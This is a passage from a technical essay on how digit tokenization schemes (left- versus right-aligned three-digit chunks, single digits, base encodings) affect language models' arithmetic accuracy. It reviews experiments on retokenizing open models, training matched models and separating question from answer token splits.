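1. **Check what the separator does to the tokens.** Commas create R2L chunks only if the model normally uses something else. For Claude this is uncertain. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, read token counts from current models as groups of three from the left, with a separate token for a space before the digits, but counts alone can't show the direction. If Claude already uses R2L chunks, the test has to run in reverse, with separators that create L2R chunks.

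2. **Write down the prediction.** For an L2R model, misalignment predicts that commas will help mainly when the answer gains a digit, and that plain sums will go wrong from the fourth digit.

3. **Control the length of the answer.** Use equal numbers of sums with and without a length mismatch, and at least 100 for each combination of lengths. Choose lengths at which the model makes enough errors on plain numbers to leave room for improvement.

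4. **Use the same sums in every format.** The minimum is plain numbers, commas from the right, an unusual separator from the right (8#302#080) and the same separator from the left (830#208#0). Plain numbers with extra spaces around the signs help to check the effect of additional tokens.

5. **Give several worked examples in the format being tested.** Match their operand and answer lengths to those of the problem. Repeat the test with fewer examples to see how much the result depends on them.

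6. **Turn reasoning off if possible.** A model that reasons first can rewrite the numbers with commas, as GPT-3.5 did when prompted, and this would hide the effect of the original split.

7. **Test restating separately.** Have the model repeat the sum with commas before answering, repeat it unchanged before answering, and answer with commas without repeating it. The unchanged version shows whether repetition helps by itself.

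8. **Save the raw output.** Count how often the model uses the requested format before removing any separators. Record the first wrong digit, its position in the token and the size of the error.

9. **Save the token probabilities if the API provides them.** Two likely candidates suggest uncertainty about a carry, while ten suggest a missing digit.

10. **Run the same sums on a single-digit model.** Any gain from commas there comes from something other than a change in digit grouping.

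11. **Record the exact model version and date.** Singh and Strouse saw some variation between runs even at temperature 0, and the size of the effect changed between versions of GPT-4 only months apart.

Even a careful separator test adds symbols that the original problem didn't have. With an open model, a researcher can avoid this by changing the tokens directly.

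## Changing the tokens directly in an open model

The network inside a language model receives a list of token numbers, not text. With a closed model, the provider's tokenizer produces that list. Anyone who runs an open model can supply a different list that decodes to the same characters. Llama 3's tokenizer splits 8302080 into 830|208|0, but a researcher can feed in 8|302|080 instead, without adding commas or other symbols.

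Changing the tokens directly tests whether a model is invariant to tokenization, as defined by Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*. A token list t is a valid split of a text x if decode(t) = x, and a model f is invariant if f(t₁) ≈ f(t₂) for any two valid splits of the same text. With a vocabulary that contains every string of one to three digits, a seven-digit number has 44 valid splits and a ten-digit number has 274, including the canonical one in each case.

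The researcher either adds a pattern to the tokenizer, such as the lookahead expression that produces R2L chunks, or builds the token list by hand. Decoding the list before each run confirms that the characters haven't changed.

Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, argue that changing the tokens directly isolates the effect of token boundaries better than typos, paraphrases or reformatting, which all change the text itself. Unlike adding separators to a number, switching between its L2R and R2L splits doesn't lengthen the question, because both splits have the same number of tokens. It also adds no familiar punctuation and no symbols that could mark the thousands.

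But the new split never occurred in the model's training data. When a tokenizer groups digits from the left, a token with one or two digits always ends a run of digits. The tokens 8 and 302 are both common in Llama 3's training data, but 8 is never directly followed by 302. The model could therefore fail on 8|302|080 because it misreads the number, even if it can add.

### How well models cope with unfamiliar splits

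*Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much performance three instruction-tuned models keep when their prompts are tokenized in unfamiliar ways. It used 20 benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. One condition split the canonical tokens at random into smaller ones, and the other split everything into single characters.

| Model | Performance kept, random | Performance kept, characters | GSM8K, canonical | GSM8K, random | GSM8K, characters |
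|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 78.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 82.0% | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 73.9% | 50.8% | 38.1% |

These results are mostly about words. Qwen 2.5 already gives each digit its own token, which can't be split further, so its numbers were tokenized the same way in every condition. Its high scores don't show that it would tolerate an unfamiliar split of a number. Llama 3.1's three-digit chunks did break up, but random splitting into smaller tokens never regroups the digits from the right.

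Zheng and colleagues also found that performance falls as the new split gets longer relative to the canonical one. By that measure, R2L chunks are a mild change because they add no tokens.

Robustness depends on the language too. Across 27 languages, Ghosh and Jyothi found that Llama 3.1 8B lost 23.8% of its performance when the text was split randomly and 41.0% when it was split into single characters. Gemma 3 12B lost 9.9% and 20.9%. A researcher can avoid much of this variation by retokenizing only the numbers in the prompt.

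### Base models and instruction-tuned models

A base model has been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues found that base models produced mostly nonsense when the prompt was split into single characters. One model's response to a request for a recipe included "I aam glade tio hear tio hear".

The base models could still read the prompt. When asked to repeat words that arrived as single characters, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B got 90.8% right and the instruction-tuned version 92.0%. Both versions did little better than chance at telling a correctly spelled word in single characters from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that both versions treat the unusual tokens as spelling mistakes, but that the base model continues in the same style while the tuned model has learned to reply fluently to any instruction.

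The chat template, which marks where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, seems to be essential. Common English words made up 7% of a small Llama model's output when it was fine-tuned without the template, compared with 79% with it.

A base model's failure on re-split numbers is therefore weak evidence about its arithmetic, and an instruction-tuned model with its usual chat template is a better choice. If only the tuned version can add numbers split into R2L chunks, that doesn't show that instruction tuning taught the model to add. Jain and colleagues followed OLMo 2 7B through training and found that its success on re-split programming problems rose sharply at the instruction-tuning stage, along with its success on normal prompts. Neither study tested base models on re-split sums, where a few worked examples might prevent the breakdown.

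### Ten-digit problems in Llama 3.1

Zheng and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 1,000 additions and subtractions of ten-digit numbers and told it to reply with only the result. Accuracy was 36.5% with the canonical L2R chunks and 70.2% with R2L chunks. Buckley had suggested in 2024 that developers could switch to R2L chunks in this way without retraining, though his tests used commas.

One of their problems is 8492079913 + 4877278482 = 13369358395. The canonical tokenization splits the operands into 849|207|991|3 and 487|727|848|2, while the R2L tokenization splits them into 8|492|079|913 and 4|877|278|482. Each operand has four tokens either way, so the gain can't come from extra computation on a longer question.

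Misalignment probably doesn't account for all the errors with L2R chunks. Among random ten-digit numbers, about 60% of sums gain a digit and about 21% of differences lose at least one. If half the problems were additions, about 41% of the answers would be misaligned with the operands. A model that failed on all of these and no others would score 59%, well above 36.5%. Zheng and colleagues don't report how many problems were additions or which problems the model missed, so this can't be checked further.

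A more serious question is how the model split its answers. Zheng and colleagues observed that models generally write canonical tokens even after an unusual prompt. If Llama 3.1 did so here, it wrote 133|693|583|95 after a question in R2L chunks, and the answer was still misaligned. Most ten-digit answers, which were aligned before, would have become misaligned too. If misalignment causes errors, the score should then have fallen, but it rose by 33.7 points. Either the model switched to R2L chunks in its answers, or something else caused most of the gain. The output tokens would show which. They are important to check because Baeumel and colleagues found that the answer's split had much more influence than the question's in networks they trained from scratch.

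A researcher could also compare several splits of the question. A ten-digit number can be split into four tokens in ten ways, only one of which is canonical. The table shows four of these splits, which the researcher would apply to both operands.

| Split of the first operand | Familiar | Lines up with the 11-digit answer |
|---|---|---|
| 849\|207\|991\|3 | Yes | No |
| 84\|920\|799\|13 | No | If the model writes 133\|693\|583\|95 |
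| 8\|492\|079\|913 | No | If the model writes 13\|369\|358\|395 |
| 849\|20\|79\|913 | No | Only in part, with either answer |

If alignment matters, then on sums that gain a digit, the second split should do best when the model writes canonical answers, and the third should do best when it switches to R2L answers. The last split is also new to the model but offers little alignment, so it helps measure how much unfamiliar tokens lower accuracy.

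### The three-digit cycle in Llama 3

Hugging Face ran a similar test on Llama 3 8B Instruct, with a few worked examples in each prompt. Average accuracy on addition was 0.699 with L2R chunks and 0.791 with R2L chunks. The gain is smaller partly because the average covers all lengths, including sums for which both directions give the same tokens.

For sums with a carry, the difference between L2R and R2L chunks repeated with every three digits of operand length. L2R chunks did slightly better when the length was a multiple of three. R2L chunks did better when the operands were one digit longer, and by a wider margin when they were two digits longer. The post compares these sums at every length, so "carry" presumably means an extra digit in the answer, not an extra token.

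The two directions change different parts of the problem at each length:

| Operand length | L2R | R2L | What changes | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 528\|491 + 671\|832 = 120\|032\|3 | 528\|491 + 671\|832 = 1\|200\|323 | Answer | L2R, slightly |
| 7 | 830\|208\|0 + 352\|945\|6 = 118\|315\|36 | 8\|302\|080 + 3\|529\|456 = 11\|831\|536 | Both | R2L |
| 8 | 830\|208\|01 + 352\|945\|62 = 118\|315\|363 | 83\|020\|801 + 35\|294\|562 = 118\|315\|363 | Question | R2L, by the most |

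Misalignment correctly predicts the result for seven and eight digits, but it also predicts that R2L chunks should do better at six digits. They may not have because the answer was unfamiliar. To write 1|200|323, the model has to put a one-digit token in front of more digits, which it never did in training. The answer to the eight-digit problem has no such unfamiliar sequence, which would help explain why the gain is largest there. Hugging Face didn't test this explanation.

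The post reports no significant difference for subtraction, multiplication or division. For subtraction, this is close to what misalignment predicts, since subtracting one number from another of equal length usually gives an answer of that length. But the subtraction result is hard to reconcile with the result for Llama 3.1. If half of the problems in that test were subtractions and the split did not affect them, accuracy on the additions must have risen by about 67 points.

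With single-digit tokens, accuracy dropped quickly once the numbers had more than a few digits. Hugging Face attributes this to the larger departure from the training data. Llama 3.1 kept 79.4% of its performance on ordinary benchmarks when its text was split into single characters, so tolerance for split words is a poor guide to tolerance for split numbers.

### How to interpret a gain or a loss

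If accuracy rises clearly under a new split, the old split was obstructing a computation the model could already do, since no training took place between the two runs. But the gain doesn't identify the algorithm, and it is evidence for misalignment in particular only if it appears mainly in problems where misalignment could cause errors.

If accuracy drops when the tokens are changed, the model may lack a way to add numbers in that form, or it may have trouble reading them. Llama 3's failure with single digits therefore doesn't show that it can't add digit by digit.

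Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, found that models given single characters rebuild the canonical tokens internally. Removing the rebuilt tokens from the early layers lowered performance, so the models were relying on them. Models vary widely in how well they handle single characters. On a set of easy science questions, single characters lowered scores by 2.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B, 24.5 points for Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 58.4 points for Mistral 7B.

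Yang and colleagues studied words, but if models rebuild numbers in the same way, an unchanged score is also ambiguous. How the number is split into tokens may not matter, or the model may have converted 8|302|080 back into something like 830|208|0 before adding.

If accuracy drops when the numbers are re-split, a simple way to narrow down the cause is to ask the model to copy them. If it can't, the drop is little evidence about its ability to add. If it copies them perfectly but still gets the sums wrong, it becomes more likely that the model can't add them. Copying may require less than adding, though, since the model could repeat the tokens one by one without working out the place value of each.

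Further training on the new split doesn't reliably solve the problem, because it can itself lower performance, as it did for Llama 3.1 8B in *Number Cookbook*. *Are Non-BPE Tokenizers Ready to Improve LLM Numeracy?* tested a method that transfers a trained model to a tokenizer with controlled digit chunks. The method did no better than plain BPE when general language ability was counted along with arithmetic.

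### What to record besides accuracy

Researchers should save the outcome of each problem under both splits, because totals can hide changes in both directions. In the test on Llama 3.1, the number of correct answers rose from 365 to 702. This could mean that 337 problems went from wrong to right and none went the other way, or that as many as 635 went from wrong to right and 298 from right to wrong. Jain and colleagues saw changes in both directions in programming and maths, where new splits led to correct answers on some problems missed under the canonical split but hurt performance on easy ones.

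The place value of the first wrong digit is more useful than its position from the left, because columns stay the same when token boundaries move. Errors that stay in the same columns suggest faulty carrying, while errors that move with the boundaries suggest a lookahead of only one place.

*Number Cookbook* adds two measures that help to separate wrong digits from missing ones. Digit match lines up the answer with the correct result at the units digit and gives the share of digits that agree. The other measure is the difference in length. For 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536, they work out as follows:

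| Answer | What went wrong | Digit match | Difference in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11821536 | Fourth digit too small by 1 | 7 of 8 | 0 |
| 1831536 | Leading 1 missing | 7 of 8 | 1 |
| 1183536 | Fifth digit missing | 4 of 8 | 1 |

An open model also provides the probability of every possible token, so the researcher can calculate the entropy exactly instead of estimating a lower bound from the top five. But the entropy can be high even when all the probability is on correct tokens, because more than one token can be correct. After a question in R2L chunks, for example, the model may divide its probability between 13 and 133, which are both correct ways to begin 13369358395. Adding up the probabilities of all tokens that agree on the next digit gives a fairer measure of the model's uncertainty about the arithmetic.

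## Training matched models that differ only in the tokenizer

Changing how a trained model's input is split into tokens at test time can show that the usual split obstructs a calculation the model has already learned, but not what the model would have learned by training on a different split. For example, Llama 3's failure with single-digit tokens is little evidence about how well the same network would add after training on single digits. To find out, a researcher has to train two networks that differ only in the tokenizer, as Singh and Strouse recommended.

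### What has to match, and why not everything can

The networks should have the same training data, architecture, number of parameters, amount of computation and random seed (the number that determines the initial weights and other random elements of training), although some of these requirements conflict.

A network's parameter count depends on the size of its vocabulary, because the network stores a list of weights for every token. In a Llama-style network with 2,048 weights per token, GPT-2's 50,257 tokens take up about 103 million parameters and Llama 3's 128,256 tokens about 263 million. The difference is roughly the size of three layers. A researcher can keep the number of layers equal and accept a larger network, or cut layers to equalize the size. Cutting layers is risky in a study of arithmetic, because it leaves the network fewer steps to work out carries.

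Matching the amount of training text also conflicts with matching the amount of computation. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 networks with different tokenizers on 100 billion tokens each. That came to about 100 GB of text for a tokenizer that works byte by byte and 471 GB for Gemma 2's. They kept the number of tokens equal because equal text would mean different numbers of training steps, which could leave some networks undertrained or overtrained.

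Meister (2026), in *TokEval*, kept the training text the same instead. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, examined 85 networks from that project, all with 24 layers and trained on the same documents in the same order. The documents came to 9.0 to 10.5 billion tokens, and the networks had 0.98 to 1.60 billion parameters, depending on the tokenizer.

Loss, the usual measure of training success, can also favour one tokenizer over another. Researchers often divide it by the number of bytes in the text to make it comparable, but Schaeffer and Koyejo show that even untrained networks still get different scores. For example, a network that spreads its probability evenly over 128,000 tokens has a loss of 17 bits on 578 as a single token and 51 bits when it is split into three (5|7|8), although the network is guessing uniformly in both cases. Exact-match accuracy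 avoids this problem because the correct digits are the same for every tokenizer.

Comparing L2R with R2L chunks avoids most of these conflicts, since both can use the same vocabulary and produce the same number of tokens. Single-digit tokenization is harder to match with chunking because a single-digit network either trains on fewer problems for the same number of tokens or processes more tokens for the same problems. It also gets more forward passes for each answer.

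Even when everything else matches, results vary by chance between training runs, so each tokenizer needs several runs. Meister retrained five configurations with three or four seeds each. On a programming benchmark, the gap between each tokenizer and the next in the ranking was smaller than the standard deviation between seeds. Repeated runs take much less compute with small networks, which Baeumel and colleagues trained with ten seeds when they varied the tokens of the question and the answer separately.

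### Hugging Face's comparison of five tokenizers

Hugging Face trained five networks from scratch, each with a different tokenizer: GPT-2's plain BPE, Llama 3's three-digit L2R chunks, DeepSeek's single digits, and R2L versions of the first two. All five used the original Llama architecture and the same mixture of web, maths and code text, about 120 billion tokens in total. Hugging Face varied the number of layers so that each network had about 1.45 billion parameters.

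The test problems covered addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, with whole numbers and decimals. Each prompt included five worked examples. The table shows average accuracy for four of the tokenizers.

| Digits | Plain BPE | L2R chunks | R2L chunks | Single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.26 |
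| 4 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

Single-digit tokenization has a clear lead for numbers of three or more digits. Differences in depth probably don't explain the overall pattern, because the BPE network did worst even though GPT-2's small vocabulary should have given it the most layers. But DeepSeek's tokenizer also splits words differently from Llama 3's, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of digit tokenization.

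The two three-digit networks are the best-matched pair. R2L chunks beat L2R chunks at every length, and Hugging Face describes most of the improvements as significant, except in multiplication. But the table is weak evidence that better alignment is the reason, because R2L leads by 0.03 even on problems with one-digit whole numbers, where both networks represent each number and any whole-number answer as a single token. Its lead at longer lengths is about the same, between 0.02 and 0.04.

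Three-digit operands are also single tokens in either direction, so with whole numbers of that length, the two tokenizers can split only longer answers differently. Misalignment could account for part of the gap at three digits, but most of the gap at one digit must have another cause, possibly chance or decimal answers in division, which the tokenizers split differently.

The relative lead grows with length, from 4% at one digit to 67% at five, as we would expect if alignment helped with longer numbers. But at five digits, that lead means getting 5% of problems right instead of 3%.

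To estimate the noise, Hugging Face trained three more networks with different seeds, all with the tokenizer whose scores varied most. It then treated the standard deviation between seeds on each task as an upper limit for every tokenizer. That limit may be too low, because Hugging Face seems to have chosen the tokenizer by how much its scores varied across tasks, which may not show how much they vary between seeds. The post illustrates the procedure with a standard deviation of 0.034. If the real values are close to that, chance could explain the differences between L2R and R2L, but not the lead of single-digit tokenization on numbers with three or more digits.

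The averages also combine four operations, although misalignment should have the largest effect on additions with a final carry. The results show that the tokenizer affects how well a network of this size learns arithmetic. But Hugging Face reported only accuracy, not which digits were wrong, so we can't tell whether the L2R network makes the fourth-digit errors that Singh and Strouse found in GPT-3.5.

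### Changing the chunk size without causing misalignment

Single-digit tokens are shorter than L2R chunks and never become misaligned, so either property could explain their advantage. *Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) separated the two by writing numbers in base 10, base 100 or base 1000 and giving the network one token for each digit in that base. In base 1000, the number 8302080 becomes 8|302|080, as it does with R2L chunks. The tokens of the operands and the answer therefore always line up, and only their size changes between bases.

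The networks came from the Pythia family, in five sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The training sets had between 8,192 and 524,288 problems, with operands of up to ten digits. Networks trained from scratch consistently needed less data with base 10 than with larger bases to reach the same performance, in both addition and multiplication. This advantage persisted in larger networks.

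Zhou and colleagues attribute this to token frequency. Base 10 has only ten digit tokens, so each one appears at least ten times as often as a typical token in the larger bases. The difference is even greater for the pairs of tokens that a network has to add. Base 10 has 100 possible pairs, while base 1000 has a million, which is more than the number of pairs of matching chunks in even the largest training set. A base-1000 network therefore can't memorize the sum of every pair and has to learn how the digits inside its tokens behave.

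*Number Cookbook* reached a similar result with networks of 0.1, 0.9 and 3 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on a single task. It compared aligned tokens of one, two and three digits after the same number of training problems. Single-digit tokens did best on integer addition, decimal addition and integer multiplication, both at the trained lengths of one to eight digits and on longer numbers. The gap was smaller in larger networks, but two- and three-digit tokens never clearly outperformed single-digit ones.

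On the study's more detailed measures, models with single-digit tokenizers also got a larger share of digits right and gave answers closer to the correct length. Splitting numbers at random during training helped models with multi-digit tokenizers handle longer numbers, but not enough to match the single-digit models.

Together, these studies show that correctly aligned three-digit tokens are still harder to learn from than single digits. So a researcher who finds more errors in a chunked model can't attribute all of them to misalignment, even if the tokenizer uses L2R chunks.

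The evidence is limited because Zhou and colleagues used the same training settings for all three bases, and they acknowledge that each might need its own. Some of their runs were also unstable, and the loss apparently collapsed. Base 10's advantage on addition mostly disappeared when they fine-tuned Pythia models that had already trained on ordinary text. Pythia's own tokenizer produces multi-digit tokens, so the larger bases probably benefited from that earlier training.

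### When the size of the error follows the size of the token

Zhou and colleagues also tested their networks on numbers longer than any in the training data. The fine-tuned networks often dropped the end of a long operand and added the other operand to what was left. How much they dropped depended on the base.

| Base | Sum | Correct answer | Network's answer | Digits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
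| 10 | 83186863480 + 3 | 83186863483 | 8318686351 | 1 |
| 100 | 73476644303 + 3 | 73476644306 | 734766446 | 2 |
| 1000 | 2929747175022 + 9 | 2929747175031 | 2929747184 | 3 |

At the token level, the network makes only one kind of error, which is to ignore the token beyond the greatest length it was trained on. In the last row, it ignores 022 and adds 9 to 2929747175. Someone who saw only the digits might infer three different faults.

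Another error depends on token size in the same way. For 16347531081 + 2, the base-100 network added 2 to each of the last two tokens, so its answer was 200 too large. The base-1000 network did the same with 8748392297087 + 2, and its answer was 2,000 too large.

These examples support the link that Bie and colleagues found between token size and how far an operand shifts. The models in that study came from different companies, but Zhou and colleagues' networks had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of problems, and the size of the shift still varied with the base. However, Zhou and colleagues present selected examples and don't count how often each error occurs.

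The maximum length a network can handle also depends on its tokens. A fine-tuned base-1000 network got about 90% of sums right when one operand had 11 digits and the other had up to eight, although its training had stopped at ten digits. Ten-, eleven- and twelve-digit numbers all have four tokens in base 1000. Accuracy quickly fell to zero once an operand reached 13 digits, which require a fifth token. In base 10, an eleventh digit already adds a token. Both networks have trouble with numbers that have more tokens than those in training, but measuring length only in digits makes the base-1000 network seem to have learned a more general method.

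Not every error fits a simple rule about tokens. The base-10 network answered 39682995318 + 2 with 3968299534, which is 3968299531 + 2 + 1. It left the final 8 out of the answer but still carried a 1 from 8 + 2. In similar examples, the larger-base networks dropped both the last token and its carry.

Networks trained from scratch hardly ever produced the truncated sums. One of them answered 26350789807 + 1 with 2635079091, as if it had dropped the final 7 and added 1 in three different columns. Networks that use the same tokens can therefore make different errors if they were trained differently, so matched networks need the same training history as well as the same architecture.

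### How the training schedule changes the comparison

A fixed token budget can make single-digit tokenization look worse than it is, because each problem takes more tokens and the model therefore sees fewer problems. In *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026) trained networks of 117 million parameters on up to 10 billion tokens of text and number problems. The problems included numbers with up to 15 significant digits.

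| Operation | Correct, multi-digit tokens | Correct, single digits | Tokens per problem, multi-digit | Tokens per problem, single digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | 92.6% | 96.2% | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| Multiplication | 29.0% | 78.4% | 31.5 | 49.7 |
| Division | 37.9% | 51.4% | 32.4 | 53.3 |

A single-digit network saw about a third fewer addition problems for the same number of tokens, but it still did better. However, the training mixtures differed. The program gave each network more practice on the tasks it did badly at, and introduced harder multiplication and division problems gradually.

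That schedule strongly affected the size of the gap. Kreitner and colleagues also scored answers by the share of significant digits that were correct before the first error. In multiplication, models with single-digit tokens scored 0.893 and those with multi-digit tokens scored 0.450. When the researchers no longer held back harder problems, the scores fell to 0.484 and 0.339, and the gap shrank by two thirds. When models trained only on addition and subtraction, the scores were 1.000 and 0.999.

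With enough training, a small network can learn to add almost perfectly with either kind of token. A difference in accuracy partway through training may only mean that one network learns more slowly, so it is not by itself evidence that the networks use different algorithms.

The study's own method, BitTokens, encodes each number as a single token based on its binary digits. A network using it got 97.7% of additions and subtractions and 97.8% of multiplications right, so a network doesn't need a separate forward pass for each digit to calculate accurately. BitTokens also corrects each binary digit separately during training, which may partly explain why it works. But it changes how the network receives the operands too, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of those corrections.

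### Larger comparisons and a misleading correlation

Of the larger comparisons from 2026, Meister's comes closest to isolating the digit rule. It used networks trained with 46 tokenizer configurations, including left- and right-aligned groups of three digits. The custom tokenizers all had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens. The benchmarks test grammar, word problems and programming rather than plain sums, so the results don't show which digit rule is best for arithmetic.

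One of its results shows that comparisons across tokenizers can easily mislead. Meister scored each tokenizer by how closely its boundaries match those of R2L chunks. For 8302080, R2L chunks would score 1, L2R chunks 0, and single digits 0.5, because splitting into single digits produces both R2L boundaries but adds four more. Across 29 tokenizers, a higher score was associated with lower accuracy on an English grammar test.

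There is no obvious reason why splitting numbers from the right would harm grammar. Meister traced the correlation between R2L alignment and worse grammar results to the algorithm that built the vocabulary. Five tokenizers used UnigramLM, an alternative to BPE, and all five happened to split numbers into single digits. They had middling alignment scores and some of the best grammar results. A BPE tokenizer with perfect R2L alignment had average grammar results.

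The networks in *TokSuite* have the same problem more severely, because Altıntaş and colleagues used existing tokenizers, such as Llama 3.2's and Qwen 3's, that differ in vocabulary, training text and treatment of spaces as well as digits. They gave all 14 networks the same initial weights for any tokens they shared, which removes one source of chance variation. The networks are public, so a researcher could test them all on the same sums, but a difference between any two networks' results would not by itself show that the digit rule caused it.

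### What matched runs would have to record

The runs so far give good evidence that networks learn arithmetic from less data with single-digit tokens than with multi-digit tokens, at least when they answer without writing out intermediate steps. The evidence that R2L chunks are better to train on than L2R chunks is weaker and comes mainly from one pair of networks. Researchers would have to record much more than average accuracy to connect either result with an algorithm.

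The most useful experiment would train L2R and R2L networks with the same vocabulary, text and layers, using several seeds for each. The researcher would then give all the networks the same additions and sort their errors by whether the sum had a final carry and which digit was the first wrong one. If only the L2R networks got the fourth digit wrong in sums with a final carry, but both kinds missed close carries equally often, the split would be responsible for the fourth-digit errors but probably not for the missed carries.

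The researcher should compare the networks at equal accuracy as well as at the end of training. A network that gets 60% of sums right will probably make different errors from one that gets 95% right, even if both are learning the same method. Saving copies of the weights throughout training makes this comparison possible. If the errors still differ at equal accuracy, slower learning is a less likely explanation.

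Testing each network on both L2R and R2L tokens would help to show whether training on L2R chunks had taught the L2R networks a different computation. An L2R network might do worse on R2L tokens than the R2L networks do just because those tokens are unfamiliar to it. The R2L networks could help to estimate the effect of unfamiliar tokens. On sums where L2R tokens are also aligned, misalignment could not explain any drop in the R2L networks' accuracy after a switch to L2R tokens.

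Even this experiment would not fully show how the networks compute their answers, because two networks can make the same errors for different reasons. Fu and colleagues examined both the accuracy of their addition networks and how those networks represented numbers. If researchers saved the weights of the matched networks, they could examine in a similar way how those networks represent numbers in the sums they get wrong.

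## Separating the split of the question from the split of the answer

A language model normally uses the same tokenizer to read and write text. When otherwise matched networks with different tokenizers make different errors, the cause could be how they read the operands or how they have to write the result. Baeumel and colleagues separated these two causes in *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (September 2026) by training small networks that split the question one way and the answer another. They concluded that the answer's split causes the differences and that the question's split hardly matters. Their training curves support this conclusion, but in their most accurate networks the question's split had about as much effect as the answer's.

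### What the size of an answer token determines

Training adjusts a network to reduce its loss, which depends on how much probability the network gave to the correct next token. The size of the answer token therefore determines both how much the network must compute in one forward pass and what training rewards it for.

If the answer to 347 + 231 is one token, the loss is −ln P(578). If the network writes the answer as three tokens, starting with the units, the loss has three parts:

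−ln P(8) − ln P(7, given 8) − ln P(5, given 8 and 7)

Baeumel and colleagues argue that these are two different learning problems with the same correct answer. They write that a network gets no partial credit for the digits it has right when the answer is one token. This is slightly too strong, because getting some digits right still lowers the loss. If a network puts all its probability on answers with the correct units digit and spreads it evenly over the other two digits, it gives 578 a probability of 1 in 100. Its loss is then about 4.6 whether the answer is one token or three, compared with 6.9 for a uniform guess over all 1,000 answers.

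But when the answer is a single token, training treats near misses like any other error. If the correct answer is 578 and the network gives 577 and 123 equal probability, training lowers both equally, although 577 has two correct digits. With three tokens, a network that gives 7 a higher probability than 8 for the units still receives the correct 8 as context during training and can get the other two digits right.

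Three answer tokens also give the network three forward passes, so the experiment can't show whether the extra passes or the more detailed loss helps more. The success of BitTokens, Kreitner and colleagues' single-token encoding, suggests that one pass can be enough when the loss is detailed. But networks with ordinary number tokens did better than those with single-token encodings at computing the mean of a list of numbers. Kreitner and colleagues attribute this to the additional passes, which let a network build its answer in steps.

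The loss also determines which errors count as small. If the correct answer is 7 (0111 in binary), BitTokens penalizes 8 (1000) more than 3 (0011), because 8 has four wrong binary digits and 3 has only one.

### The two-by-two experiment

Baeumel and colleagues trained four-layer networks with about 3.4 million parameters to add two numbers. All the networks had the same 1,003 tokens: the numbers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a filler token. A network that worked in single digits never used the tokens for 10 to 999. The question and the answer could therefore be split differently without changing the network. Only the tokens after the equals sign counted towards the loss.

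They padded every number to three digits with zeros and included only sums up to 999. No answer was longer than the operands, so token misalignment could not occur. They also wrote the digits in reverse, which turns 347 + 231 = 578 into 743 + 132 = 875. In this order, a network can work out each digit without needing the ones after it, as in column addition.

For each of the four combinations, they tried 18 training settings with ten random seeds each, for a total of 720 networks. For each combination, the table shows the average accuracy of the five best checkpoints (saved copies of a network) on 500 sums that were not in the training data.

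| Question | Answer | Example | Whole answer correct | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 7\|4\|3 + 1\|3\|2 = 8\|7\|5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Digits | Whole number | 7\|4\|3 + 1\|3\|2 = 875 | 0.989 | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 743 + 132 = 8\|7\|5 | 0.986 | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Whole numbers | Whole number | 743 + 132 = 875 | 0.853 | 0.964 | 0.922 | 0.857 |

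The claim that the answer's split matters most rests on training curves of loss and accuracy over 200,000 steps. Networks that used digits for both question and answer reached full accuracy quickly with every seed. Networks that used whole numbers for both did not learn reliably and ended up less accurate. The mixed networks resembled whichever of these used the same format for the answer.

### Whether the split of the question matters

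In the table, however, accuracy was much lower only when numbers were left whole in both the question and the answer. Splitting only the question into digits raised accuracy from 0.853 to 0.989, and splitting only the answer raised it to 0.986.

The curves and the table disagree partly because they measure different things. The curves show all ten seeds at a single training setting, with a learning rate of 0.0001 (the learning rate controls how much each correction changes the weights). The best checkpoints of the mixed networks all came from a learning rate of 0.001, so the curves don't show those networks at their best setting. The table shows only the best few of 180 networks per combination, so it gives little information about a typical one. The answer's split seems to have strongly affected how reliably the networks learned at the setting shown in the curves, while both splits seem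 to have affected how accurate the networks could become.

A second set of networks, trained with digits in the usual order, gives some idea of how much the accuracies vary by chance. Their four best checkpoints averaged 0.957 with digit questions and whole-number answers, and 0.899 with whole numbers throughout. For a network that uses only whole-number tokens, reversing the digits renames the tokens without changing the task, so the change from 0.853 to 0.899 must come from chance or from the choice of checkpoints. Digit questions also had a smaller advantage this time, about 0.06 instead of 0.14, but they still cut the error rate by more than half. With digit answers, both kinds of question reached 1.000.

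One plausible reason is that the network needs to get information about digits from somewhere. Questions split into digits provide it directly, and answers split into digits provide it through the loss. When both use whole-number tokens, the network gets neither source. The tokens for 347 and 348 start out as unrelated symbols, and the network has to learn from the sums alone that they are neighbours. Fu and colleagues similarly point out that, in single-token addition, the training examples would look exactly the same if the numbers were remainders modulo 1111 instead of 1000, so nothing in them favours base 10.

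Fu and colleagues also trained networks nearly a hundred times larger, with about 320 million parameters, on sums up to 999 with a single token for every number. With the optimizer AdamW, which Baeumel and colleagues also used, one of two runs suddenly began to solve unseen problems after long training, and the other never did. Evidently, this version of the task can be hard to learn even for a network of that size.

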